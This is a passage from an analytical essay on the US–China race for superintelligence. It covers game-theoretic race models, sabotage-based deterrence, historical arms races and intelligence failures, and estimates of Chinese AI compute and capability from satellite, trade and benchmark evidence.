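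The next danger is losing control of the AI. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its owner if the owner lost control of it. Katzke and Futerman add that the advantage would be decisive only if capabilities grew extremely fast, since slower growth would let other states keep up. Control is also likely to be hardest when growth is very fast. Finally, even if the winner kept control of its system, the few people in command of it would gain enormous power at home, which a democracy might not survive.

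In the trust game, these dangers reduce the value of racing alone. Suppose that winning is worth 5 and a disaster −10. If racing alone carries a 5 percent risk of disaster, it is worth 4.25 on average, still more than mutual restraint. At a 10 percent risk it is worth 3.5, and the prisoner's dilemma turns back into a Stag Hunt. Katzke and Futerman call this a "trust dilemma", in which each state would race only if it believed the other was going to. However, the danger does not make holding back alone any safer, because a state that did so would still suffer from its rival's disaster. With the other payoffs unchanged, a state would need to be 80 percent sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. Katzke and Futerman therefore rely on verification. They think inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from ordinary civilian AI, a technical claim that does not follow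 from their strategic argument. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) has since presented a mathematical model of how self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

The weak point is that the result depends on how likely a loss of control is, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on that. In the example, the government races whatever its rival does if the risk is 5 percent, but might not if it is 10 percent. A government may also fear defeat more than disaster. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare such a government to the Cold Warriors who said "Better dead than Red", and suggest that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind.

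Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the danger was a reason to race. He said a healthy American lead would leave time to spend on safety, and that Washington could then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan requires the United States to reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and then to intimidate or disarm China without intolerable losses. Their own case against racing resembles Katzke and Futerman's, but gives more weight to the possibility that the United States would lose. They also expect a race to divert time and money from safety research and make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety.

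They also worry that talk of a race could create one. If Americans insist that China is racing when it is not, China may conclude that it should start. In the trust game, a Chinese government that heard such talk would correctly lower its estimate of *p*.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang agree that a bid for dominance would alarm rivals, and they propose using that alarm to deter such bids. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call their system mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. If any state makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals will sabotage the project. They might first secretly corrupt training runs, then bomb data centers if that failed. Since every state knows this, none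 should try. The three think sabotage is so easy that the leading AI powers are already in this position. To keep deterrence stable, they recommend that states announce in advance how they would escalate, let rivals see into their data centers and build those centers far from cities.

Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the United States seriously considered a similar attack in the early 1960s, to cripple China's nuclear program. But the comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect, because a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an unmistakable attack, while a state practicing MAIM has to act before the dangerous event, based on its own estimate of how close a rival is. Since AI progress is hard to observe, the state could strike too late, or strike a project that was no threat.

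In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum see some merit in the idea, because each side would slow the other down instead of speeding up. But they expect it only to delay advanced AI, and they warn that threats of sabotage could lead to military escalation. They add that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, the only threat left would be a missile strike, and the arrangement would become dangerously unstable.

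That last objection describes a security dilemma. Protecting a data center from hackers is a sensible precaution for any company, but under MAIM it also removes a rival's means of stopping that company, and the rival may decide to strike while it still can.

Karl Mueller of RAND, in the collection from Perry World House and RAND, examines how a state might avoid preventive attacks on its AI program. He argues that threats of retaliation work poorly against cyberattacks and quiet sabotage because the attacker may hope to remain unidentified. Threatening to damage the attacker's own AI program may not help either, since a state that is losing the race might gladly accept damage to both programs. Mueller also mentions that a state can make its threats of retaliation more believable by putting likely targets near civilians. Hendrycks and colleagues instead advise building data centers far from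 civilians. This would reduce the number of deaths in an attack, but it would also make an attack easier to contemplate.

It is also uncertain whether anyone would carry out the more violent threats. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless computer work. They think this could change if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed, and note that the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba. Mueller adds that China might prefer to let the Americans do the expensive pioneering work, then steal the results and put them to better use.

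### How decisive would a lead be?

The case for a decisive lead starts with AI that speeds up AI research. Better systems would help build still better ones, and some researchers expect this process to end in an "intelligence explosion". Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of this process may already be visible, because AI coding agents now play a crucial role in AI engineering. They cite William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think a century's worth of technological progress is likely to happen in a decade if nobody agrees to slow down. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half of respondents thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

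Faster research does not by itself make a lead decisive. Suppose two states are six months apart, and each one's progress becomes ten times faster once it reaches a certain level of AI. By the time the laggard reaches that level, the leader has made progress that would have taken five years at the old rate. But the laggard is still only six months behind. The lead is decisive if the leader can use those six months to disarm its rival or stop its program for good. Otherwise, the laggard soon has the same systems.

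The political scientist James Fearon doubts that a leader could move that fast. In his chapter of the Perry World House and RAND collection, he argues that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, production methods and thousands of small decisions before an army can use it. Many of those decisions involve people with conflicting interests, and better analysis does not resolve those conflicts. Software is an exception, since a new cyberweapon needs no factory. Fearon concedes that a state able to disable an enemy's communications while protecting its own could gain a large battlefield advantage, at least for a time.

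Espionage could shorten the lead further, as Mueller's account of a Chinese strategy of following closely suggests. A thief who copies a model's weights still needs the chips to run it on a large scale, so theft may not be enough for the laggard to catch up. In the race models, spying would also increase the danger if it kept governments close together and well informed while they still believed that a small lead would be decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues found the most danger under those conditions.

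Nuclear weapons are the hardest test for the claim that the first state to develop superintelligence could dominate the world. Hendrycks and colleagues describe several ways AI might undermine nuclear deterrence. It might find every mobile missile launcher, make the ocean "transparent" so that submarines could no longer hide, or enable a missile defense that left the enemy unable to strike back. They call the result a "strategic monopoly" and distinguish it from advantages that would let a state subdue its adversaries without upsetting nuclear deterrence.

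Fearon argues that none of this is likely to work well enough. Nuclear weapons changed world politics because they let a state destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion. To remove this kind of protection, AI would have to enable a state to destroy all of an enemy's usable nuclear weapons at once or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets.

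A disarming strike would need thousands of things to go right on the first attempt, with no realistic rehearsal. If it had 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9 percent reliable, the whole strike would work only 37 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent if each step were 99.999 percent reliable. Without a test, nobody could be sure which figure was right, and an attacker who misjudged it could lose several cities. In Fearon's view, no amount of intelligence can make up for the lack of a test.

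The defender can also make the problem harder for the attacker. It can build decoys, cut its command systems off from outside networks and choose its movements at random so that analysis can't predict them. It could put submarines in inland waters such as Lake Baikal, or use new kinds of missile that change course in flight. If missile defenses became nearly perfect, it could smuggle small bombs into the enemy's country in advance. Many of these measures do not require advanced AI.

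Rendall and colleagues are not reassured. They compare people who ask whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas who wonder how humans might defeat them. They add that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. Fearon answers that it becomes hard to discuss policy usefully if people may credit AI with any power consistent with the laws of physics. On that premise, he argues, the only rational course would be to try to destroy all work on AI at once, and racing to get it first would make little sense. Fearon has the stronger argument about weapons that anyone can describe. The gorilla comparison shows only that his list of obstacles may be incomplete, which is a reason to be less certain but not to expect a decisive first strike.

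His argument applies only to states with secure nuclear forces, so a country without them could still lose everything to a rival with far better AI. He also accepts that smaller gains matter. AI that made a first strike more likely to succeed, but still not safe, could start an expensive race to restore deterrence and, in a crisis, make each side fear that the other was about to strike.

Even if Fearon is right about the weapons, governments may not believe him. Mueller argues that stability depends more on what leaders expect of AI than on what it can do, so their behavior in crisis exercises is worth studying. He cites Japan in 1941 as a state that went to war out of strategic desperation, and thinks China's leaders could feel similarly desperate if they expected to lose the AI race for good.

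## History: how visible earlier weapons were and what followed

Historians can check Mueller's point about expectations against older weapons, because they now know what governments feared and what their rivals had. Battleships took years to build, in shipyards that foreign officers visited. Long-range missiles stood at launch sites that satellites could photograph. Soviet scientists developed biological weapons in institutes that also worked on vaccines. Battleships were the easiest of these to see, so they should have caused the least trouble if seeing a rival's weapons were enough to calm a government.

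### The battleships Germany never built

Before the First World War, German laws set how many battleships the navy would order each year, and the Reichstag debated the money in public. The program was a deliberate challenge to Britain. In *Was the Anglo-German Naval Race a Mirage*, Seligmann (2016) writes that Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz reasoned that if Germany had 60 battleships, Britain would need at least 90 to be certain of victory, and could neither pay for nor crew that many.

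In late 1908, British officials learned that Germany had quietly promised contracts for ships it was not due to order until April 1909. Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* describes the alarm that followed. The Admiralty had expected Germany to have 13 dreadnoughts, the newest type of large warship, by the spring of 1912. It now expected 17 and thought 21 possible, while Britain would have 18. The public took up the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait", and the government, which had ordered two dreadnoughts the year before, eventually ordered eight. Germany had ten in the spring of 1912 and did not reach 21 until after the First World War had begun.

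The intelligence behind the scare was mostly true. After a Danzig shipyard turned him away, Trevor Dawson, an executive at the arms firm Vickers, walked out on the ice in front of it and saw a battleship's keel that should not have been there yet. He also reported that the arms maker Krupp was buying 1,020 tons of nickel for six months' work, about as much as the main British arms firms together used in a year. Tirpitz admitted in March 1909 that he had promised two contracts early, though he said he had only wanted a better price.

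The Admiralty wrongly assumed that Germany would also finish the ships early. German yards needed 36 to 40 months for a large warship, partly because the navy made hasty design changes and its armor supplier, which had a near monopoly, delivered late. British visitors had seen the excellent workshops but knew little about these delays. By his own later account, the naval attaché Philip Dumas told the Admiralty in August 1908 that the yards were starting early to keep men in work during a slump. But officials stopped believing Tirpitz's assurances once his secret came out. Gerald Spicer of the Foreign Office wrote that what mattered was "what they can do when the need arises," which a count of existing ships could not show.

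Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, hoped that openness would help. In a speech printed in Hansard's *Vote of Censure*, he passed on Germany's declaration that it would not have 13 dreadnoughts before the end of 1912. He accepted this in good faith, but pointed out that Germany could stockpile gun mountings without breaking its word and that its intentions might change. He suggested that the two admiralties exchange figures directly, because he knew of no other way to stop the scares. Until then, he said, "lack of information may also be a reason for proceeding" with new ships.

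The two governments never properly tried his idea. The Evening Post's *Germany and Britain* (1911) reported that they had agreed to an exchange in principle, but a year later Winston Churchill, by then in charge of the navy, would say only that negotiations were in progress (Hansard, 1912). *Pulling Away from the Precipice* (Seligmann, 2024) recounts that the British attaché who had promoted the exchange in Berlin grew more suspicious of Tirpitz after the effort failed. The race eased mainly because Germany could not outbuild Britain and began to spend more on its army.

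Some revisionist historians argue that the Admiralty worried more about France and Russia than about Germany, and used the German threat to get money. Seligmann replies that by August 1914 Britain had ordered 32 dreadnought battleships and stationed them facing Germany. His account also makes the race an imperfect example of a security dilemma, because the British were right about Tirpitz's aims, though they misjudged how fast he was building. Yet many Germans sincerely feared that the Royal Navy would sink their fleet in harbor without warning, as it had once done to the Danes.

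### The missile gap

American officials in the 1950s could observe much less, because the Soviet Union kept foreigners away from most of its territory. In August 1957 the Soviets successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a weapon able to reach the United States, and within weeks they launched the satellite Sputnik on the same type of rocket. The CIA's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* attributes the resulting belief in a "missile gap" to Soviet secrecy, limited intelligence, biased analysis, Soviet boasting and the real success of the tests.

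The number of Soviet missiles mattered because enough of them might have made a surprise attack possible. The US State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* judged that 400 to 500 ICBMs ready to fire in mid-1961 would give Moscow very high assurance of severely damaging American bomber bases and unprotected missile sites. A CIA memo, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), lists the forecasts the agencies made in 1960. The table compares them with the joint estimate of September 1961, published in the US State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

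| Estimate of Soviet ICBMs ready to fire | 1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy, made in 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| CIA, made in 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force, made in 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |

In April 1960, an interagency working group reported that the test range at Tyuratam was the only operational ICBM site. High forecasts of Soviet missile numbers persisted because they rested largely on what analysts thought the Soviet Union could build and would want. Photographs from the CORONA satellites, which began to arrive in August 1960, did much to lower the forecasts. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, also reported that senior generals regarded Nikita Khrushchev's boasts about the missile as a bluff. Outside the test range, the Soviet Union deployed only four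 launchers for its first ICBM.

The CIA's 1968 talking paper *History of the 'Missile Gap'* maintained that the agencies' estimates had contributed to the crisis but had not caused it. The CIA had an interest in saying so, but Sputnik would have frightened the public regardless of the estimates.

The new count did not stop the American buildup. According to the CIA, the United States had started or sped up about a dozen strategic attack programs after 1957. RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) argues that the scare helped set patterns that lasted throughout the Cold War. Even the September estimate, which found few missiles, repeated the belief that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred as soon as practicable. The United States later deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In a 1967 speech, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said that the Soviet Union had few ICBMs in 1961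 but could have built many more. The United States had planned against that capacity, he said, and so had built a larger force than it turned out to need.

Satellite intelligence reassured Washington but gave Moscow a new reason for fear. In October 1961 McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that American nuclear forces were far stronger than the Soviet Union's. This ended Khrushchev's bluff about Soviet strength, and many historians count the exposed weakness among his reasons for sending missiles to Cuba a year later.

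### Treaties that satellites made possible

Counting weapons was more useful once the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted a limit. In 1972 they signed two agreements, known together as SALT I. One restricted missile defenses and the other froze the number of long-range missile launchers. The Americans had 1,054 launchers on land and the Soviets about 1,600. Neither side had to admit inspectors. Each monitored the other with its own "national technical means", mainly satellites, and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide the restricted weapons from them.

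U.S. and Soviet negotiators limited launchers because satellites could see silos but not the warheads inside them. Both countries then put several warheads on each missile. The United States, for example, deployed 550 Minuteman III missiles, each able to carry three warheads. If these replaced 550 single-warhead missiles, the number of warheads could rise from 550 to 1,650 without adding a launcher. A limit on data centers could fail in a similar way if better software got more out of each chip.

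Later negotiators tried to close this gap. The 1979 SALT II treaty, which never entered into force, counted a missile as carrying multiple warheads if any missile of its type had been tested with them. The 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles added on-site inspections. Satellites had made the first limits possible, but stricter limits required new counting rules and more trust.

### A weapons program inside civilian science

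The Soviet biological weapons program is the past case most like AI, because the same laboratories, equipment and people could serve medicine or war. President Richard Nixon renounced American biological weapons in 1969, and the 1972 convention banning such weapons had no system of inspection. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its program. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organization for vaccines and drugs, whose institutes also turned anthrax, plague and smallpox into weapons. At its height the whole program employed tens of thousands of people.

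Even a fatal accident did not reveal the Soviet biological weapons program. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military compound in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western experts argued about the cause for more than a decade, and the American biologist Matthew Meselson at first found the official account plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson and his colleagues investigated in the city and reported in 1994 that most of the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the compound on a single day. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, had already described the scale of the program after defecting to Britain in 1989, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, had acknowledged the program in 1992.

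Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. If so, real American restraint failed to reassure Soviet officials because they could not see it or did not believe it. However, a former weapons scientist has reason to remember his motives as defensive, and the program's managers would have found the assumption useful whether or not they believed it.

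The Soviet biological weapons program set off no American buildup comparable to the one that followed the missile gap, because Washington did not know how large the program was. Opacity can therefore delay a spiral as well as feed one, though it also leaves the other side unprepared. The comparison with AI is limited because Biopreparat's managers hid its military work, which was illegal and had no commercial value, while AI companies advertise their models and put up enormous buildings to train them. But in both cases outsiders can learn little about a building's purpose by looking at it, and the best evidence about the Soviet program came from a person who had worked inside it.

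### 1914 and the 1930s

Historians disagree about both of the standard cases, 1914 for the spiral model and the 1930s for the deterrence model. Before 1914, governments could follow the size of each other's armies through published laws and budgets. Russia planned a large expansion of its army, due for completion around 1917, and German generals feared that Germany could not win a war after that. On this reading, fear of falling behind led Germany to back Austria-Hungary without conditions in July 1914 and then to attack France.

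Military Strategy Magazine acknowledges this account but argues instead that the arms race escalated because the great powers kept using deterrence and armed threats to outmaneuver one another. 1914-1918-online's *Arms Race prior to 1914, Armament Policy* agrees with historians who find that the buildup of armies helped cause the war amid worsening crises.

Other scholars doubt that fear was the main motive. In the 1960s Fritz Fischer argued that German leaders wanted to expand and accepted war as the way to do it. In 2007 the political scientist Keir Lieber used newer evidence to argue that they expected a long and bloody war, not a quick victory, and chose it anyway. If Fischer and Lieber are right, 1914 is closer to the deterrence model, and Jervis's view that leaders overestimated the advantage of attacking explains less than he thought.

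The 1930s seem to support the opposite conclusion. The Concord Review's *World War One* (2024) argues that Hitler would have found it much harder to persuade his generals to enter the Rhineland or risk war over Czechoslovakia if Britain and France had matched German rearmament after 1933. In *Arms Races and the Coming of the Second World War* (2021), the historian Joe Maiolo disputes the common view that war came because the democracies armed too little. He argues that the arms race had effects of its own and determined when the war broke out. Every great power entered the race with a plan to win it or at least cope with it, and the race ruined all of those plans.

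Governments can react differently to the same kind of intelligence mistake. In 1909, an exaggerated estimate of German shipbuilding led Britain to build more ships. The historian Wesley Wark found that British intelligence later underestimated German rearmament until about 1936, then exaggerated it until after the Munich crisis of 1938. The exaggeration made British leaders more willing to give Hitler what he wanted in 1938, because they feared that German bombers could devastate London.

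### Do arms races end in war?

Political scientists have compared many disputes to see how often arms races lead to war. In 1979 Michael Wallace examined 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965. Of the 28 that followed an arms race, 23 (82 percent) ended in war, compared with three (4 percent) of the other 71.

Critics objected that Wallace had counted each world war once for every pair of countries that fought in it, and they questioned how he measured an arms race. In 1983 Paul Diehl combined the pairs into single disputes and used a different measure. This left 86 disputes, 12 of which followed a buildup on both sides. Three of those 12 (25 percent) ended in war, compared with 10 of the other 74 (14 percent). With so few cases, one war more or less would change the 25 percent figure by about eight percentage points. Ten of Diehl's 13 wars had no mutual buildup before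 them.

Susan Sample tried to settle the argument in 1997 by comparing the different measures and lists of disputes. She found that the link held but was weaker than Wallace had reported. In many of the apparent exceptions from before 1945, the same rivals were at war within five years. After 1945 the link largely disappeared among the major powers, perhaps because nuclear weapons made war too dangerous.

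Each of these studies began with disputes, so they could not include arms races that never led to one. In 2005 Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison avoided this problem by starting with pairs of rival states and identifying their arms races separately. They still found that arms races made disputes and war more likely. A later study by Rider, Michael Findley and Diehl found that the connection appeared only between states with a long-standing rivalry.

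That result bears on whether arms races cause wars. Two governments that expect to fight over a province will probably arm first, so arms races would come before wars even if they did nothing to cause them. Researchers cannot assign arms races at random, and controlling for past rivalry only partly solves the problem, because the data do not include governments' private expectations of war. The studies justify treating a mutual buildup between old rivals as a warning sign, but they provide little evidence about whether ending the buildup would prevent the war.

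The findings on arms races and war would also be hard to extend to AI. Researchers identified arms races mostly from military budgets, which leave out most spending on AI, and nearly all their evidence on war between great powers comes from before 1945.

### What an analogy can show

Writers on AI more often draw on a single precedent, nuclear weapons. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from it. Critics object that AI is too different from nuclear weapons because it is a general-purpose technology developed mostly by companies, and because experts disagree more about its dangers. Hatz replies that such differences can make the comparison useful. For example, if a nuclear policy worked only because inspectors could track uranium, it would help to know that before copying the policy for AI.

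One failure in Hatz's review is the United States' offer after 1945 to hand nuclear weapons over to an international authority, which the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to lock in American dominance. One study that Hatz covers argues that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable and found that limits served them both. Another notes that Soviet spies penetrated even the secret atomic bomb project, and predicts that rivals in AI would also stay close behind a leader.

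A precedent can show that something is possible, and sometimes how it came about, but not how likely the same thing is with AI. This is a particular problem when the person making an argument also chooses the precedent, since someone who wants restraint can cite 1914 and someone who wants speed can cite the 1930s.

The weapons programs suggest that opacity is a matter of degree. In 1909 the Admiralty had German laws, budgets and visits to shipyards, yet it expected 17 German dreadnoughts when there would be only ten. In 1960 the CIA had little more than the traces of missile tests, and its forecast of Soviet missiles for the following year was at least six times the later count. Western governments missed most of the Soviet biological weapons program for over a decade. The errors grew as the weapons became harder to see, though three cases are too few to establish a rule. Britain had the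 clearest view of the three and still panicked, because it feared ships that Germany had not yet built. A government that knew exactly what a rival's AI could do today might still race out of fear of what it would do in two years.

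## Measurement: how much of a rival's AI progress can be seen

No government knows exactly what a rival's AI can do today. Governments can learn a good deal about the inputs, because a large data center uses as much electricity as a small city and is visible to satellites. But a better training method may exist only in a few files and in the heads of the people who wrote them, so outsiders tend to know less about what a rival's AI can do than about the resources used to build it.

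### A data center seen from above

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to estimate how much compute Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, has at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. The paper compares that estimate with the compute at the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Cottier and Bye started with the cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling units on a roof indicate how much power the machines inside can draw. Horinger has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. The roofs in the north zone have far fewer cooling towers, too few for AI servers, so the pair excluded that zone, which left four buildings. To judge which were running, they looked for water vapor above the towers, parked cars, and smears of color around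 the fans. A spinning fan leaves a smear because the satellite records each color at a slightly different moment.

The rest of the estimate is a series of multiplications. The unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. The share of racks in use comes from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*.

| Step | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Power that the four buildings can cool | 286 megawatts | Satellite images and a model of cooling units |
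| Share of racks in use, about 76% | 216 megawatts | A reported figure for the whole district |
| Remove the building not yet running | 170 megawatts | Signs of operation in the images |
| Chips installed | 105,000 Ascend 910C and 8,000 Ascend 910B | Estimates of Huawei's sales four months earlier |
| Total compute | 81,000 H100-equivalents | Huawei's disclosures about its chips |
| Share of Colossus 2's capacity | About 7% | A similar estimate for Colossus 2 |

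Cottier and Bye had no photographs of the chips, so they inferred the types from what Huawei was selling when each building was nearly ready. Their 90 percent confidence interval for Horinger's capacity runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 has about 14 times Horinger's estimated capacity, or some 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Even if the Colossus 2 figure were exact, Horinger's capacity could be from 3 to 12 percent of it. Colossus 2 is clearly far larger, but the ratio between the two is uncertain by a factor of about four.

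The 7 percent figure also compares only two sites, though a developer can spread its work over several. Cottier and Bye think two other Chinese data centers probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. Huawei's documents indicate that the servers can both train large models and run them for users. If they mostly run models for users, the site contributes little to the next frontier model. The estimate does not cover who rents the machines, how good their software is, or whether the resulting model can break into a bank's computers.

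However, construction gives some warning of future computing capacity. In August 2026 only one more AI building was going up at Horinger, and the earlier ones had taken about two years each. Epoch AI therefore projects that the site will have 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. An unconfirmed report describes a second phase with as many as 50 buildings. That would change the projection, but satellite images would show the construction long before the chips arrived.

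### Totals that differ by a factor of fifteen

Estimates for the whole of China are much rougher. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) found that published figures for the country's data center capacity differ by a factor of 15. Several of the largest data center landlords have never listed on a stock exchange, and most primary sources are in Chinese. The paper's own count, based on more than 1,000 facilities, came to over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 for the United States. These totals include data centers of all kinds, so they are only a loose guide to AI capacity.

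The Chinese government also publishes a national total. According to China AI Dispatch's *The Dark Pool*, it is more than six times the combined computing power of the world's 500 fastest listed supercomputers. *The Dark Pool* argues that different counting methods are unlikely to explain so large a gap, and suggests that Western estimates miss a great deal. But the supercomputer list measures high-precision arithmetic, while AI mostly uses lower-precision arithmetic, which an H100 performs about 15 times faster. If the Chinese total counts lower-precision arithmetic, that difference alone could account for the gap.

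Trade records are another way to count chips. The database in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs and production data to estimate where AI chips have gone. Customs data miss smuggled chips, so Epoch AI estimates those separately, at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents moved to China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, is about eight times the computing capacity at Horinger. If the highest estimate is right, smuggled chips made up most of China's AI compute.

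Chinese companies can also rent chips that never enter China. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that they could be using between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents this way, but stresses that nobody has published the true amount. At the top of that range, the rented compute would be over a hundred times the compute found by satellite at Horinger.

Some conclusions hold despite errors of this size. The main limit on Huawei's chip output is high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to handle large models. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. An American official can therefore be confident that the United States leads in making AI chips, but much less confident about how many chips Chinese developers can use.

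Military use is the hardest part to see. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which tried to add up demand for compute instead of supply, put government surveillance, military-related AI and industrial systems together at 45,000 H100-equivalents, but listed them among the uses that were hardest to estimate. Some military capabilities are hidden even from the states they are used against. Rendall and colleagues point out that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival had already broken into its networks.

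### The same chips, better methods

Chips are an imperfect guide to capability because developers don't all use them equally well. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the published designs and data collections of each year from 2019 to 2025 to measure how much methods had improved. Better data had the same effect as a 12-fold increase in compute, and better model design the same effect as a 3.7-fold increase. If the two gains multiply, a developer using 2025's methods needed about one forty-fourth of the compute that 2019's methods required for the same result.

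That is a larger factor than the gap between Horinger and Colossus 2. Chinese developers and their rivals can both read the published methods, so the advance does not show that Chinese developers have closed the gap. But a laboratory that kept even part of such an advance secret could do much more with its chips than outsiders expected.

Outsiders usually learn about secret methods from people, by hiring them, spying on them or reading their leaked remarks. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a leaked transcript in which Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, discussed its compute and Huawei's hardware in unusual detail. Such a source may reveal what satellites can't, but an outsider has to judge whether the speaker was well informed and honest.

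### Judging a rival by its released models

Once a company releases a model, anyone with access can test it. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, published tests of three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. The best American model solved over 20 percent more of the software engineering and cybersecurity tasks than DeepSeek's best. The testers could run the DeepSeek models on their own machines because DeepSeek publishes its weights, but Chinese testers cannot do this with the leading American models, whose weights are secret.

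Newer models have replaced the ones in that comparison, but its limits still apply. It measured what DeepSeek chose to release, so it gave a minimum for what the company could do. It also came from a department whose head, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as proof of American dominance, so a Chinese official would have had reason to discount them even if the tests were fair.

Researchers combine many benchmarks into indices to reduce the influence of any single test. Epoch AI gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a confidence interval from about 151.5 to 158.4. The scores of rival models often fall within a range that wide. Different indices can also show different rates of progress. Epoch AI examined four measures and found a speedup on three of them, but not the fourth, around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in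 writing before they answer.

Individual benchmarks have well-known flaws. Questions or close copies of them can get into a model's training data, which inflates its score. Once models score near the maximum, a test can't show further improvement. Results also depend on how much time and which tools the testers provide. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities most useful for AI research are getting harder to measure. A state that wanted to look weak could also train a model to fail certain tests, or not release it.

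Public information can still come as a shock. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best public one on several tests. A week later Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day, and President Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry. Much of the alarm concerned a training cost of less than $6 million. DeepSeek had published that figure a month before R1's release. It was for the final training run of a previous model, and DeepSeek had explained that it excluded earlier research and experiments. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wanted tighter export controls, argued that the cost was roughly in line with the existing trend.

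Secrecy explains only part of this episode, because investors overlooked a public technical paper and then misread its most striking number. American observers underestimated DeepSeek before the release, and many probably overestimated it for a few days afterwards.

### What OpenAI had kept to itself

Outsiders often cannot test the most capable models. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist gave them an unusual look at such models by publishing the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns by predicting vast amounts of text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen.

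Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate a model's loss. At each point in a text, the tester records the probability that the model gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities, so a loss of *L* corresponds to a typical probability of *e*^(−*L*).

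According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a later model, which began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, about 0.76. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37, 40 and 47 percent. Small changes in loss can evidently accompany very large changes in what a model can do.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyzed the 13 models for METR. They found that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

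The record also showed what was behind the steady improvement customers had seen in OpenAI's products from 2023 to 2025. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Nearly all of the progress came from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models.

It is debatable how much of this was secret. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that the bend in the curve fits what close observers already knew. They knew that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, and its president had described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research producing results at once. This is a good reason to think a well-informed rival could have guessed the direction of the curve, but it doesn't show that the rival could have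 guessed the sevenfold change, which a military planner would most want to know.

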